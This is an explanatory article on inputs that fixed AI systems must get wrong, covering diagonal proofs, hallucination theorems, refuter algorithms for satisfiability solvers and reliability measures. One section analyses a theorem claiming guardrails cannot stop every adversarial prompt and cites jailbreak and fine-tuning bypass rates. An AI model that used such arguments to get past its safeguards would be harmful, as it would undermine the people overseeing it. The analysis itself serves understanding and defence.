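# Inputs on which a fixed AI system is guaranteed to fail, and what they show about its reliability

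## What it means for a fixed system to fail on an input

A counterexample to an AI system is an input that the system gets wrong, where someone can establish the right answer. Almost any system that stays the same while people test it has counterexamples. Some researchers prove that one must exist. Others write algorithms that read a solver's description and produce an input it gets wrong, search for failures by computer, or collect questions that existing models have already failed. It is easy to read too much into these results, because a program with a guaranteed failure can still be right nearly every time anyone uses it. Passing millions of tests doesn't rule out a failure either.

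The system may be a solver for logical formulas, a classifier that labels photographs, or a language model with a search tool. It is *fixed* if its code or weights, instructions, tools and sampling settings do not change during the test. An *instance* is one input to the task, such as a formula, a question or a game position.

### The set of errors

Write x for an instance, f(x) for the system's answer and c(x) for the correct one. The system's errors then form a set:

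E = { x : f(x) ≠ c(x) }

*Worst-case reliability* is the system's lowest score on any allowed instance. For a system that always gives the same answer to the same input, it is 1 if E is empty and 0 otherwise.

*Average-case reliability* depends on a distribution D, which specifies how often each instance occurs. It equals 1 − μ(E), where μ(E) is the probability that an instance drawn from D lies in E. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) defines an algorithm's error probability in this way, separately for each input size.

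Suppose a task has a million allowed instances, all equally likely, and a system is wrong on exactly one of them. Its average-case reliability is 99.9999% and its worst-case reliability is 0. Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on who chooses the inputs. If a thousand customers each submit one random instance, the chance that any of them gets a wrong answer is about 0.1%. Someone who knows the bad instance can submit it repeatedly and get a wrong answer every time. That person has in effect replaced D with a distribution that puts all its weight on one instance, and under that distribution the average-case reliability is also 0. An average-case figure therefore means very little unless the distribution is given with it.

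*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions" and robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances". NIST is revising the framework that contains these definitions. Safety researchers tend to focus on the worst case. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream evaluation reports averages, while alignment work has to bound the probability and size of the worst outcomes, which a good average can hide.

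The gap between the two measures also appears in trained networks. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a neural network to decide whether a point in 500-dimensional space lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre, so the correct answer is always known. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million fresh random ones. They then found errors by taking a point on one sphere and moving it along the surface in whatever direction made the network do worse, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. The errors were also close to ordinary inputs. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error they found was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

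### "Every system has a bad input" and "one input defeats every system"

Two sentences that sound alike make very different claims:

- For every system f there is an instance x with f(x) ≠ c(x).
- There is an instance x such that, for every system f, f(x) ≠ c(x).

For many tasks and many classes of system, mathematicians can prove that every system fails on at least one instance. That instance may differ from system to system, and no single instance of an ordinary question makes every possible system fail. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, for example, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will get it right.

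Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) show in *Constructive Separations and Their Consequences* that if no algorithm of a certain kind can solve a problem, each algorithm of that kind fails on an infinite sequence of inputs, which can differ from one algorithm to another. For most reasonable kinds of algorithm, the sequence must be infinite, because a programmer could write a finite list of exceptions and their correct answers into the code and get a new algorithm with no errors. Patching therefore fixes known failures, but the patched program is a different f with a different E, and the theorem applies to it too.

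Proving that a system must fail on some inputs does not show how common those failures are. An algorithm that errs on one binary string of each length makes infinitely many mistakes, but at length 100 it fails on less than one input in 10^30. Bogdanov and Trevisan therefore distinguish worst-case hardness from average-case hardness. If a problem is hard in the worst case, every efficient algorithm makes infinitely many mistakes on it, while if it is hard on average, every efficient algorithm fails on a set of inputs that has noticeably large probability. Their survey also covers results that, under standard assumptions, rule out some natural ways of deriving average-case hardness from worst-case hardness for problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check.

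The distinction disappears under one distribution, which Leonid Levin found. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi gave the proof that Bogdanov and Trevisan present. The distribution gives each string a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program, together with its input, that prints the string, so strings with short descriptions get most of the weight. Suppose a fast algorithm for some decidable problem (one that a computer can solve given enough time) errs with probability at most 1/n³ on strings of length n. If it errs on any string of length n, the alphabetically first such string has a short description, because a computer can find it by following a fixed procedure in which only n varies. That string therefore has a weight of at least roughly 1/(n log² n), which exceeds 1/n³ once n is large. This would contradict the assumed error rate, so the algorithm can err only at smaller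 lengths, and therefore on only finitely many strings. However, it may be impossible to sample efficiently from this distribution, and nobody should expect the inputs of a working product to follow it.

### What a counterexample needs

Someone must be able to establish the correct answer for the exact input that the system received. This requirement is easy to miss when testers make an input by altering another one. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) separates three definitions in use for an original input x and an altered version x′. The error-region definition requires the system's answer to x′ to be wrong for x′, f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The prediction-change definition requires only that the system's answer changed, f(x′) ≠ f(x). The corrupted-instance definition requires the system's answer to x′ to differ from the correct answer for x, f(x′) ≠ c(x). Only the error-region definition matches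 the set E above, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) still uses to define adversarial examples. It is also the hardest definition to apply. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) sets it aside because testers usually have no label for the altered input.

The definitions agree when the original answer was right and the change is too small to change the correct answer. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a sloth with each pixel shifted by at most 0.0078. The shift changes the classifier's answer from "three-toed sloth" to "race car", with more than 99% confidence both times, though any person can see that the animal is still a sloth. Judging by eye is less reliable when the changes are larger, and in ordinary benchmarks the answer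 key may be wrong.

The task must also be one that something could solve, whether a different program or a person with the same information. Every predictor is wrong about half the time when asked to name the result of a fair coin toss before the toss, and these errors reveal nothing about any of them. A task that defines the right answer as the opposite of one program's output still meets this requirement if that program always finishes, because another program can run it and reverse the result.

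The system also has to stay fixed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that a changed tool description, an updated document collection or an overbroad permission can undermine an otherwise capable model. It considers a reliability claim valid only if it includes a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. If a provider replaces a chatbot's weights in April, a failure from March concerns a system people no longer use.

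Finally, the failure should recur. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks from psychological testing. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions of the prompt that differ only in irrelevant details. The study offered models a choice between a gamble paying 20 tokens half the time and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, repeated each choice 50 times, and then varied the wording and the order of the options. Newer models were generally more consistent on both measures. The study measures consistency rather than correctness, because a choice between gambles has no single right answer, but the same checks can be applied to failures. A failure that persists across reruns but disappears under rewording is a genuine counterexample at that one x, though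 poor evidence that the system cannot handle the question.

### Systems that answer at random

Many AI systems can give different answers to the same input. A language model normally chooses each next piece of text by a weighted random draw. Setting its "temperature" to zero makes it always take the likeliest option, which should remove the variation but in practice does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to server load. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can slightly change the sum. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can alter that order. The server returns the same outputs when given exactly the same set of requests, but a user neither sees nor controls the other requests, so from that user's point of view the answers vary at random.

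The remedy is to replace "wrong on x" with p(x), the probability that the system errs on a fixed input x, taken over only the system's own randomness. Average-case reliability becomes 1 minus the average of p(x) over D, and worst-case reliability becomes 1 minus the largest p(x) on any allowed input. Saying that the system *fails* on an input then requires a threshold. Bogdanov and Trevisan count an input as bad if p(x) is at least 1/4. Below that level, for a yes-or-no question, repeating the run and taking the majority answer drives the error towards zero. Chen and colleagues consider only algorithms that, on every input, give one particular answer with probability at least 2/3, and they treat that answer as the algorithm's answer.

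Language models come with no such promise, and evaluators have turned to repeated trials. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability θ on a given task, pass^k for that task is θ^k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) sets out this relationship for its 507 office-workflow tasks, with 20 trials each. Two hypothetical systems show why repeated trials matter. System A always solves 90 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 10. System B solves every task with probability 0.9.

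| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case reliability | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |
| pass@8 | 90% | over 99.99% |
| Worst-case reliability | 0% | 90% |

System A has ten counterexamples that anyone can reproduce. System B has none by the 1/4 threshold, but it will usually fail a customer who needs eight successes in a row. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that accuracy alone cannot distinguish these two kinds of system. They ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed it on another attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that published scores too often rest on a single run.

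How much of the failure is due to chance depends on the model. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents diagnose 90 faults in web services, three times each. Agents using GPT-6 Luna, the weaker of two OpenAI models, solved 32–36% of the cases in some runs but not others. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the figure was 7–8%. The agents using Luna failed every run on another 14–16% of cases when they could investigate over many steps, and on 26% when they had to answer in a single call. These cases are candidates for true counterexamples, but three runs are limited evidence, because an agent with a 70% chance of error on a case would fail all three about a third of the time.

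An instance can also have p(x) close to 1 and still rarely occur. Kohli and colleagues describe agents that matched human performance on average at finding a goal in three-dimensional mazes. Random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high failure probability, but a deliberate search found such mazes, and some were surprisingly simple.

### How strong the guarantee is

A claim that a system fails may rest on a proof, a run or a sample. A proof can establish the failure without anyone running the system, but it applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, and some proofs show that a failing input exists without producing it. In a run, someone submits x to the fixed system and compares the output with c(x). If the system has no randomness, one wrong output shows that E is not empty and that worst-case reliability is 0; a system that answers at random needs repeated runs. For a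 sample, the tester draws instances from D and counts the errors, which gives an estimate of μ(E) that has a margin of uncertainty and is valid only for D.

Claims that a system does *not* fail are harder to establish. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra held that testing can reveal bugs but never show their absence. According to *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, he allowed an exception when the number of possible inputs is finite, since one can try them all. Trying every input is infeasible for a large neural network. Kohli and colleagues instead use formal verification, which calculates bounds on the outputs for a whole range of inputs at once. Their method certifies only true properties, but it may fail to certify some of them.

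Sometimes we can prove that a network has no errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network on their two spheres. Its behaviour is determined by 500 coefficients, and it is free of errors exactly when every coefficient lies between about 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all of them did, so E was empty and worst-case reliability was 1. After training on only a million points, well over half of the coefficients were out of range, so the network must have had errors, even though it made none in 20 million random tests.

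The strength of a claim about a constructed failure depends heavily on how researchers obtained the evidence. They have done so in five ways: by proof, by running an algorithm that works from the solver's description, by reasoning from a limit common to a whole family of systems, by searching with a checker, and by collecting questions that models got wrong.

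## Proofs that every predictor has an input it gets wrong

Suppose a system can answer only "yes" or "no", and someone asks it, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If it answers "no", it has done what the question describes, so the correct answer was "yes". If it answers "yes", it has not answered "no", so the correct answer was "no". The system is wrong either way, however it works.

The question still has a correct answer, which a bystander can find by running a copy of the system and checking whether it answers "no". But the bystander has no general advantage, because they get stuck in the same way when asked whether they themselves will answer "no".

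This is a small *diagonal construction*, which defines the correct answer as something other than what a given system outputs. The name comes from Georg Cantor's proof that some infinite sets are larger than others, which changes the entries along the diagonal of a table. The same step works on tasks that never mention the system, such as continuing a sequence of bits, so it is not limited to artificial questions about the system's own answer.

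### Sequences that defeat a predictor

A predictor reads a string of 0s and 1s and guesses the next one. Assume for now that it always finishes and always makes the same guess after the same string. To build a sequence that defeats it, run it on the empty string and make the first bit the opposite of its guess. Then run it on that one bit, make the second bit the opposite of its new guess, and carry on in the same way. If p(x₁…xₜ) is the guess after t bits, the rule is

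xₜ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁…xₜ)

The predictor is wrong about every bit, however long the sequence runs.

For example, a predictor might guess whichever bit has been more common so far, and guess 0 when there is a tie. Its first guess is 0, so the first bit of the defeating sequence is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. That produces a tie, so it guesses 0 and the third bit is 1. The defeating sequence is 101010…, which simply alternates. A predictor that always guesses the opposite of the last bit gets this sequence right from the second bit onwards. But if its first guess is 0, its defeating sequence is 111111…, which is even simpler.

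In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind against Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formula for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. According to Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam took the aim of Carnap's programme to be a universal learning machine. Such a machine would have to be computable, meaning that a program could do its calculations. If the observations followed any computable pattern, it would also have to reach a point after which it always gave the next observation in that pattern a probability above 0.5.

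No computable machine can learn to predict every computable sequence of bits. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof of this than Putnam's original, for machines that output probabilities rather than guesses. The proof builds a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a bit to which the machine gives a probability of at most 0.5. The sequence is computable because the machine is, but the machine never gives the correct next bit a probability above 0.5. Putnam concluded that a "cleverest possible" learning machine could not exist.

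Putnam's example was a sequence in which the prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so an adequate formula had to be able to as well. Carnap objected that no physicist would seriously consider a law of this kind. They disagreed about which inputs a system needs to handle, and the proof cannot settle that.

Putnam also thought that scientists escape the problem because they propose theories and use the first one that fits the data. Sterkenburg disagrees. If a program generates the theories, the whole procedure is computable, so a specific method of this kind, like Carnap's formula, has a sequence that defeats it.

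The theorem does not apply to predictors that no program can compute, though nobody can run such a predictor. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes one that takes a weighted average of all computable predictors and shifts weight towards those that have done well. On every sequence, its total loss (a penalty for giving low probability to what actually happened) exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant.

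Shane Legg asked how complicated a defeating sequence has to be. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, measures the complexity K of a predictor or a sequence by the length of the shortest program for it. A program for the defeating sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short routine that runs it and reverses each guess. For a predictor p and its defeating sequence ω, therefore,

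K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

where c is the same constant for every predictor. A simple predictor thus fails on some simple sequence. The extra computing time is small too, because reversing a bit costs almost nothing.

It follows that a predictor has to be complex to be general. By Legg's definition, a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n, and some predictors with complexity only slightly above n can do this. Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that is all zeros after some point, however irregular the beginning.

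### What random guessing changes

The construction depends on computing the predictor's next guess, so an obvious defence is to guess at random. Legg counters this by having the builder of the sequence simulate the predictor, estimate how likely it is to guess 0 or 1, and choose the less likely bit. If the predictor guesses 1 with probability 0.7, the next bit is 0, and the predictor is right with probability 0.3. Random guessing still helps, but it gives the predictor at best an even chance on each bit, which it gets by making both guesses equally likely.

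Over 1,000 bits, a deterministic predictor gets none right on its defeating sequence. A fair coin gets about 500 right on every sequence, including that one. No predictor can guarantee more than about half, so the coin has the best possible worst-case performance. But it is useless, because it also gets only half the bits right on 000000…, where almost any sensible method would soon stop making mistakes.

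Running a random predictor many times and taking the majority answer does not help, because the builder has made sure that the correct answer is never the more likely one. A predictor that guesses by coin flip is sometimes right only because the builder chooses each bit without seeing the flip. If the builder saw it first, every guess would be wrong. Similarly, a system that answers at random is always wrong about "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", because the correct answer depends on the one it gives.

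### The theorem that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) applies the diagonal construction to language models. It treats a model as a computable function that returns a string of text for every input string. A "ground truth function" f gives exactly one correct output for each input. The model trains on examples of inputs paired with their correct outputs, passing through a series of states. It hallucinates with respect to f if, in every state, it gives a wrong output on at least one input. This definition covers any error, whereas "hallucination" usually means a plausible-sounding falsehood.

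The proof starts with a set of models that a program can list one after another. All models that run in polynomial time belong to such a set, and Xu and colleagues say that this includes every existing language model. The proof lists every training state of every model as Model 0, Model 1 and so on, and every possible input string as s₀, s₁ and so on. It then defines the correct answer to each string sᵢ as something other than Model i's answer. This diagonal construction makes every model on the list wrong on at least one input.

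A small change makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs. The correct answer to each string now has to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. In this made-up example, the letters stand for answers:

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | a | b | a |
| Model 1 | b | a | b |
| Model 2 | b | c | c |
| Correct answer must differ from | Model 0 | Models 0 and 1 | Models 0, 1 and 2 |
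| Correct answer | b | c | d |

Model 2 is right about s₀ and s₁ but wrong about s₂ and every string after it. In general, Model k is wrong on every string from sₖ onwards, so it can be right on only finitely many inputs. The same argument works for any single computable model, because its training states form a list of their own. Asking the model to check its own work doesn't help, because the model and its checking together are another computable function.

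The proof guarantees errors on a function built from the models' own answers. That function is computable, because a program can run the listed models and then choose a different answer. This program gets every input right, but it isn't on the list. Error-free programs also exist for many ordinary tasks, such as adding two whole numbers. The theorem rules out a training procedure that reaches an error-free state for every computable function it might have to learn.

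Xu and colleagues go further and conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because the formal world is part of the real one. This is the weakest step in the paper. Whether the Earth orbits the Sun does not depend on what a chatbot says, and nothing in the proof shows that the questions people actually ask have answers arranged to contradict the models. Other arguments in the paper use fixed tasks. Listing every string of length n over a two-letter alphabet takes exponentially many steps, so a polynomial-time model must fail at it once n is large enough. The argument about satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment makes a logical formula true, also assumes that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm. Under that assumption, every polynomial-time solver gets some formulas wrong, and there are algorithms that find such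 formulas for a given solver.

The paper also states limits on the result. A model that never answers never hallucinates, although the argument applies again once it answers a question outside its training data. Xu and colleagues hold that their theorem does not apply to models that get information about f from elsewhere, such as a database or a search engine. But the proof still applies if the database is fixed before anyone chooses f, because the model and database together are one computable system, and somebody can build an f that contradicts it. Adding facts about f to the database afterwards changes the system, so the proof no longer applies.

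They advise against letting language models make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids such as guardrails or human control. This may be good advice, but it does not follow from the theorem, which proves only that errors exist. To justify the advice, we would also need to know how often the errors occur and how much damage they do.

### The reply that errors can be made rare

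Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its importance. They first strengthen it. Xu and colleagues construct an assignment of correct answers for a given list of models, whereas Suzuki and colleagues show that a single assignment makes every computable language model wrong on infinitely many inputs, although there is no input that all of them get wrong. No program can compute this assignment, because such a program would itself be a language model with no errors.

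Their positive theorem concerns the probability of an error on an input drawn from a distribution. It states that there is a training method that, given enough training examples, brings this probability below any chosen level, such as 1%. An unlucky training set can prevent this, but with enough examples the probability of that also falls below any chosen level. The same method works for every distribution of inputs and every assignment of correct answers, including assignments that no program can compute.

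The conditions are strict. The training questions must be independent draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask, and every training answer must be acceptable. There must also be enough examples, and to know in advance how many are enough, the trainer needs some guarantee about how long the inputs are likely to be. Suzuki and colleagues prove that without such a guarantee, for any training method and any fixed number of examples, some task and distribution produce an expected error rate of at least one half.

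The training method in the proof is memorisation. The model stores every training question with its answer, repeats that answer if the question recurs, and returns a blank for anything else. This works because most inputs are no longer than some fixed length, and there are only finitely many strings up to that length. With enough examples, the training set will include nearly all the strings users are likely to send.

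The number of examples needed can be enormous. Suppose that inputs are written in a 27-character alphabet, that 99.5% of them are at most 20 characters long, and that we want both the error rate and the risk of a bad training set to be under 1%. The bound in the proof is then about 1.7 × 10³⁴ examples. A cleverer method can't avoid this problem in general, because Suzuki and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows exponentially with input length. In their view, this shows that any realistic guarantee has to use the regularities of natural language, which their theorem leaves out. They don't conclude that real language models need this much data.

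The negative and positive theorems are compatible because infinitely many errors can still be very rare. The memorising model satisfies both theorems. It returns a blank on infinitely many strings, but it has stored nearly all of the strings that people send.

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is to blame, not the diagonal argument. They are right that the diagonal argument cannot explain an observed error rate, since it is compatible with almost any rate. But their own theorem does not predict a particular chatbot's error rate either, because real training data contains mistakes and users ask questions that differ from the training questions. If someone deliberately looks for inputs on which the chatbot fails, the input distribution changes and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

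### A theorem about guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev (2025) asks whether any set of guardrails can reliably stop people who look for failing inputs from getting prohibited material out of an AI system. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in 2026.

The paper starts from a policy that divides prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It assumes that prompts can be any length and proves that infinitely many are then unacceptable. A second version, for real systems, allows only a finite but enormous number of prompts. It treats every guardrail as a *checker*, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the statement is true and it can verify the proof. The theorem is that for every checker, there is a true statement it will not accept, whatever proof it is given. This is a form of Kurt Gödel's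 1931 incompleteness theorem, and the proof follows a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

The true statement has the form "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many prompts. Suppose the checker could verify it for at least one of them. Then a program could search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, and print that prompt. The program would consist of some fixed code and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits if n is a million. For large enough n, the program would be shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement the checker verified. So for such n, the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt.

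The proof does not establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, but a guardrail only has to decide whether the prompt is acceptable. A guardrail that blocks every prompt cannot prove statements about program length either, yet no prompt gets past it, although it makes the system useless. To show that every *useful* guardrail fails, a proof would need further premises about which prompts the system has to answer and why no program can separate them from the rest.

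The version for real systems has a further difficulty, because if the number of possible prompts is finite, a finite table listing the right verdict for each one exists in principle. The table would be too large for anyone to build, as the paper's remarks on the number of possible prompts show, but that limit comes from its size and not from Gödel's theorem.

Vassilev also extends the theorem to claim that there are truths no AI system can ever prove, and thinks humans share this limit. Supporters of the Lucas–Penrose argument disagree, and use Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds surpass machines.

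NIST announced the article on 9 June 2026 as a mathematical proof that a fixed set of guardrails "is not universally robust against adaptive adversarial prompts". NIST adds that some prompt will get the system to ignore its rules, however carefully developers design them. Vassilev's wording in the announcement varies, and one version is more cautious, claiming only that some prompt can "potentially" defeat any defence. In the abstract of the published article, Vassilev mentions only "limitations for robustness".

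Help Net Security's more definite headline, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), drops the word "finite", although the article includes it. Gödel's result applies to consistent theories that can express enough arithmetic, but both the announcement and the article describe it as a limit on any theory with a finite set of basic statements. Some weaker theories are complete, including the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. Having finitely many rules is therefore not enough to make a system incomplete or to make a guardrail fail.

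The announcement and the article both report that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that breaks a system. NIST recommends that developers keep searching for such prompts, update the guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. This advice is sound whether or not the theorem holds, because people keep getting past guardrails. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. Help Net Security adds that attacks using fine-tuning, or further training, bypassed the safeguards of two commercial models in 72% and 57% of cases. Those two figures have no bearing on the theorem, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights and the theorem is about prompts sent to an unchanged system.

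## Algorithms that turn a solver's description into instances it gets wrong

A *refuter* is an efficient algorithm that produces inputs on which a particular solver errs, usually by working from a description of that solver. The task's correct answers are fixed in advance, as in deciding whether a logical formula can be true, whereas a diagonal construction makes a system fail by choosing correct answers that contradict the system's output.

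### Satisfiability, P and NP

A logical formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". It is *satisfiable* if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes the formula true. For example, "(p or q) and not p" is satisfiable, because it is true when p is false and q is true, but "p and not p" is not. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but finding one that makes the formula true may be slow, because a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments.

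P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. By the Cook–Levin theorem, a program can translate any NP problem into a satisfiability problem in polynomial time. A polynomial-time solver for satisfiability would therefore show that P = NP.

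Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody had published a proof by 28 November 2026 (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*). In October, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported, OpenAI disproved a related conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that satisfiability takes exponential time even for formulas made of three-variable clauses. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Neither result settles whether satisfiability has a polynomial-time solver.

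### Turning a yes/no solver into a search

In *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) consider any polynomial-time algorithm B that answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a formula is satisfiable. They prove that if B does not solve satisfiability, another efficient algorithm can read B's description and print at most three formulas, at least one of which B gets wrong.

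If B's errors have proofs that are quick to check, the Cook–Levin translation can turn the statement "B is wrong about some formula of length n" into a formula to give to B. If the statement is true and B answers "no", B is wrong about that formula. If B answers "yes", further questions might lead to the formula of length n that it gets wrong. Nobody knows how to apply the translation when B's only errors are "yes" answers to unsatisfiable formulas, because proving such an error means showing that every assignment fails, and there is no known quick way to check that in general.

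Gutfreund and colleagues avoid this problem with a second algorithm, S, which answers "yes" only when it has found a satisfying assignment. Given a formula x, S does the following:

1. It asks B whether x is satisfiable. If B answers "no", S answers "no" and stops.
2. If B answers "yes", S sets the first variable to false and then to true, and asks B about each of the two resulting formulas.
3. If B answers "yes" to either, S keeps that setting and moves on to the next variable.
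4. If B answers "no" to both, S stops and returns the current formula and the two it made from it. A formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of those two is, so B cannot be right about all three.
5. Once every variable has a value, S checks whether x is true. If it is, S answers "yes" and gives the assignment. If it isn't, B has said "yes" to a false formula with no variables left, and S returns that formula.

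For example, B might classify "(p or q) and not p" as satisfiable. Setting p to false leaves "q", and setting p to true leaves a formula that is always false. If B classifies both results as unsatisfiable, its three answers are inconsistent. B is wrong about "q", but S can return all three formulas without identifying which one B got wrong.

### A formula about the search's own failures

The next step uses the statement "there is a satisfiable formula x of length n for which S does not find a satisfying assignment". A proof of it consists of x and an assignment α. To check the proof, a program checks that α satisfies x, then runs S on x and checks that S does not answer "yes". Both checks are quick, so the Cook–Levin method can translate the statement into a formula, Φₙ, whose variables stand for the bits of x, the bits of α and a record of the checking computation. Φₙ is satisfiable exactly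 when the statement is true, and any assignment that satisfies it encodes a satisfiable formula x on which S fails.

Suppose the statement is true for some n. The refuter then runs S on Φₙ, with one of these results:

- S catches B in a contradiction, or finds that B has said "yes" to a false formula. The refuter prints the formulas involved.
- S answers "no". This happens only if B answered "no" to Φₙ, which is satisfiable, so the refuter prints Φₙ.
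- S finds an assignment that satisfies Φₙ, and with it a satisfiable formula x that S misses. The refuter runs S again, this time on x. S cannot answer "yes", because it misses x. Either B answers "no" to x, and the refuter prints x, or S catches B in an error during the search, and the refuter prints the formulas involved.

The simplest case is a solver B that returns "no" on every input. S then also returns "no" on every input and misses every satisfiable formula, so Φₙ is satisfiable for every n at which a satisfiable formula exists. The refuter runs S on Φₙ, S queries B once on Φₙ, B returns "no", and the refuter prints Φₙ, which B got wrong.

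A solver B that always answers "yes" fails differently. If S tries false first, it sets every variable to false, so it misses exactly the satisfiable formulas that need at least one true variable. It also sets every variable in Φₙ to false, but this assignment cannot satisfy Φₙ, because it would then describe a formula x that the all-false assignment satisfies, and S does not miss such formulas. S is therefore left with a false formula that has no variables, to which B has wrongly said "yes".

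The refuter needs up to three formulas only because B gives no evidence for its answers. Vereshchagin (2011), in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, restates the argument for a solver that must output either a satisfying assignment or "don't know", in which case one formula is enough. The refuter runs the solver on Φₙ and prints Φₙ if the solver outputs "don't know". Otherwise, it prints the formula x that the solver's assignment describes.

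### What the refuter needs

The refuter needs B's description because Φₙ contains a step-by-step account of what B does. It also needs a limit on B's running time because that account must have a definite length. If B takes at most nᵃ steps on inputs of length n, the refuter takes at most n^(d·a²) steps, where d is a constant. The exponent contains a² because the length of Φₙ is a power of nᵃ, and B must then process Φₙ.

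The guarantee also holds only at lengths n where S misses a satisfiable formula. If P ≠ NP, there are infinitely many such lengths for every polynomial-time B, but the refuter has no information about which lengths they are. At other lengths Φₙ is unsatisfiable, and B may be right about everything the refuter prints.

Gutfreund and colleagues point out that their lemma does not depend on P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a correct polynomial-time solver exists, and a refuter can use it to find formulas that the solver B gets wrong. The assumption P ≠ NP matters because it ensures that every polynomial-time solver makes errors.

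An algorithm can sometimes generate these instances without the solver's description. Gutfreund and colleagues cite a later result by Atserias on small circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates. It shows how to generate hard instances for a circuit by giving it inputs and observing its outputs, without seeing how it works. The proof still relies on the circuit being small.

### Solvers that answer at random

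If B is randomised, Gutfreund and colleagues run it many times, take the majority answer and record the random choices. With those choices fixed, the majority answer is the same every time, so the argument for deterministic solvers applies. They show that almost any single record of random choices works for all formulas of a given length on which B clearly favours one answer. Formulas on which B is close to evenly split need separate treatment.

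This produces up to three formulas, and the majority answer is wrong on at least one of them. B therefore errs on that formula at least about half the time. If the refuter picks one of the three at random, it finds that formula a third of the time, so B errs with a probability of about 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Gutfreund and colleagues stated a figure of 3%, without trying to find the best one. Vereshchagin calculates that their method gives nearly 1/6 if the length of the formulas may vary, and nearly 1/24 if the refuter must print formulas of exactly the requested length.

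Vereshchagin then raises the 1/6 to nearly 1/3 by choosing among the three formulas with unequal probabilities. The refuter uses the repeated runs to estimate u, the frequency of B's majority answer, for each formula. If u is less than 2/3 for some formula, the refuter prints that formula. B gives each answer to it at least about a third of the time, so it errs that often whichever answer is correct. If u is higher than that for all three, the refuter chooses each formula with probability proportional to 1/(2u − 1), which favors the formulas B answers less consistently.

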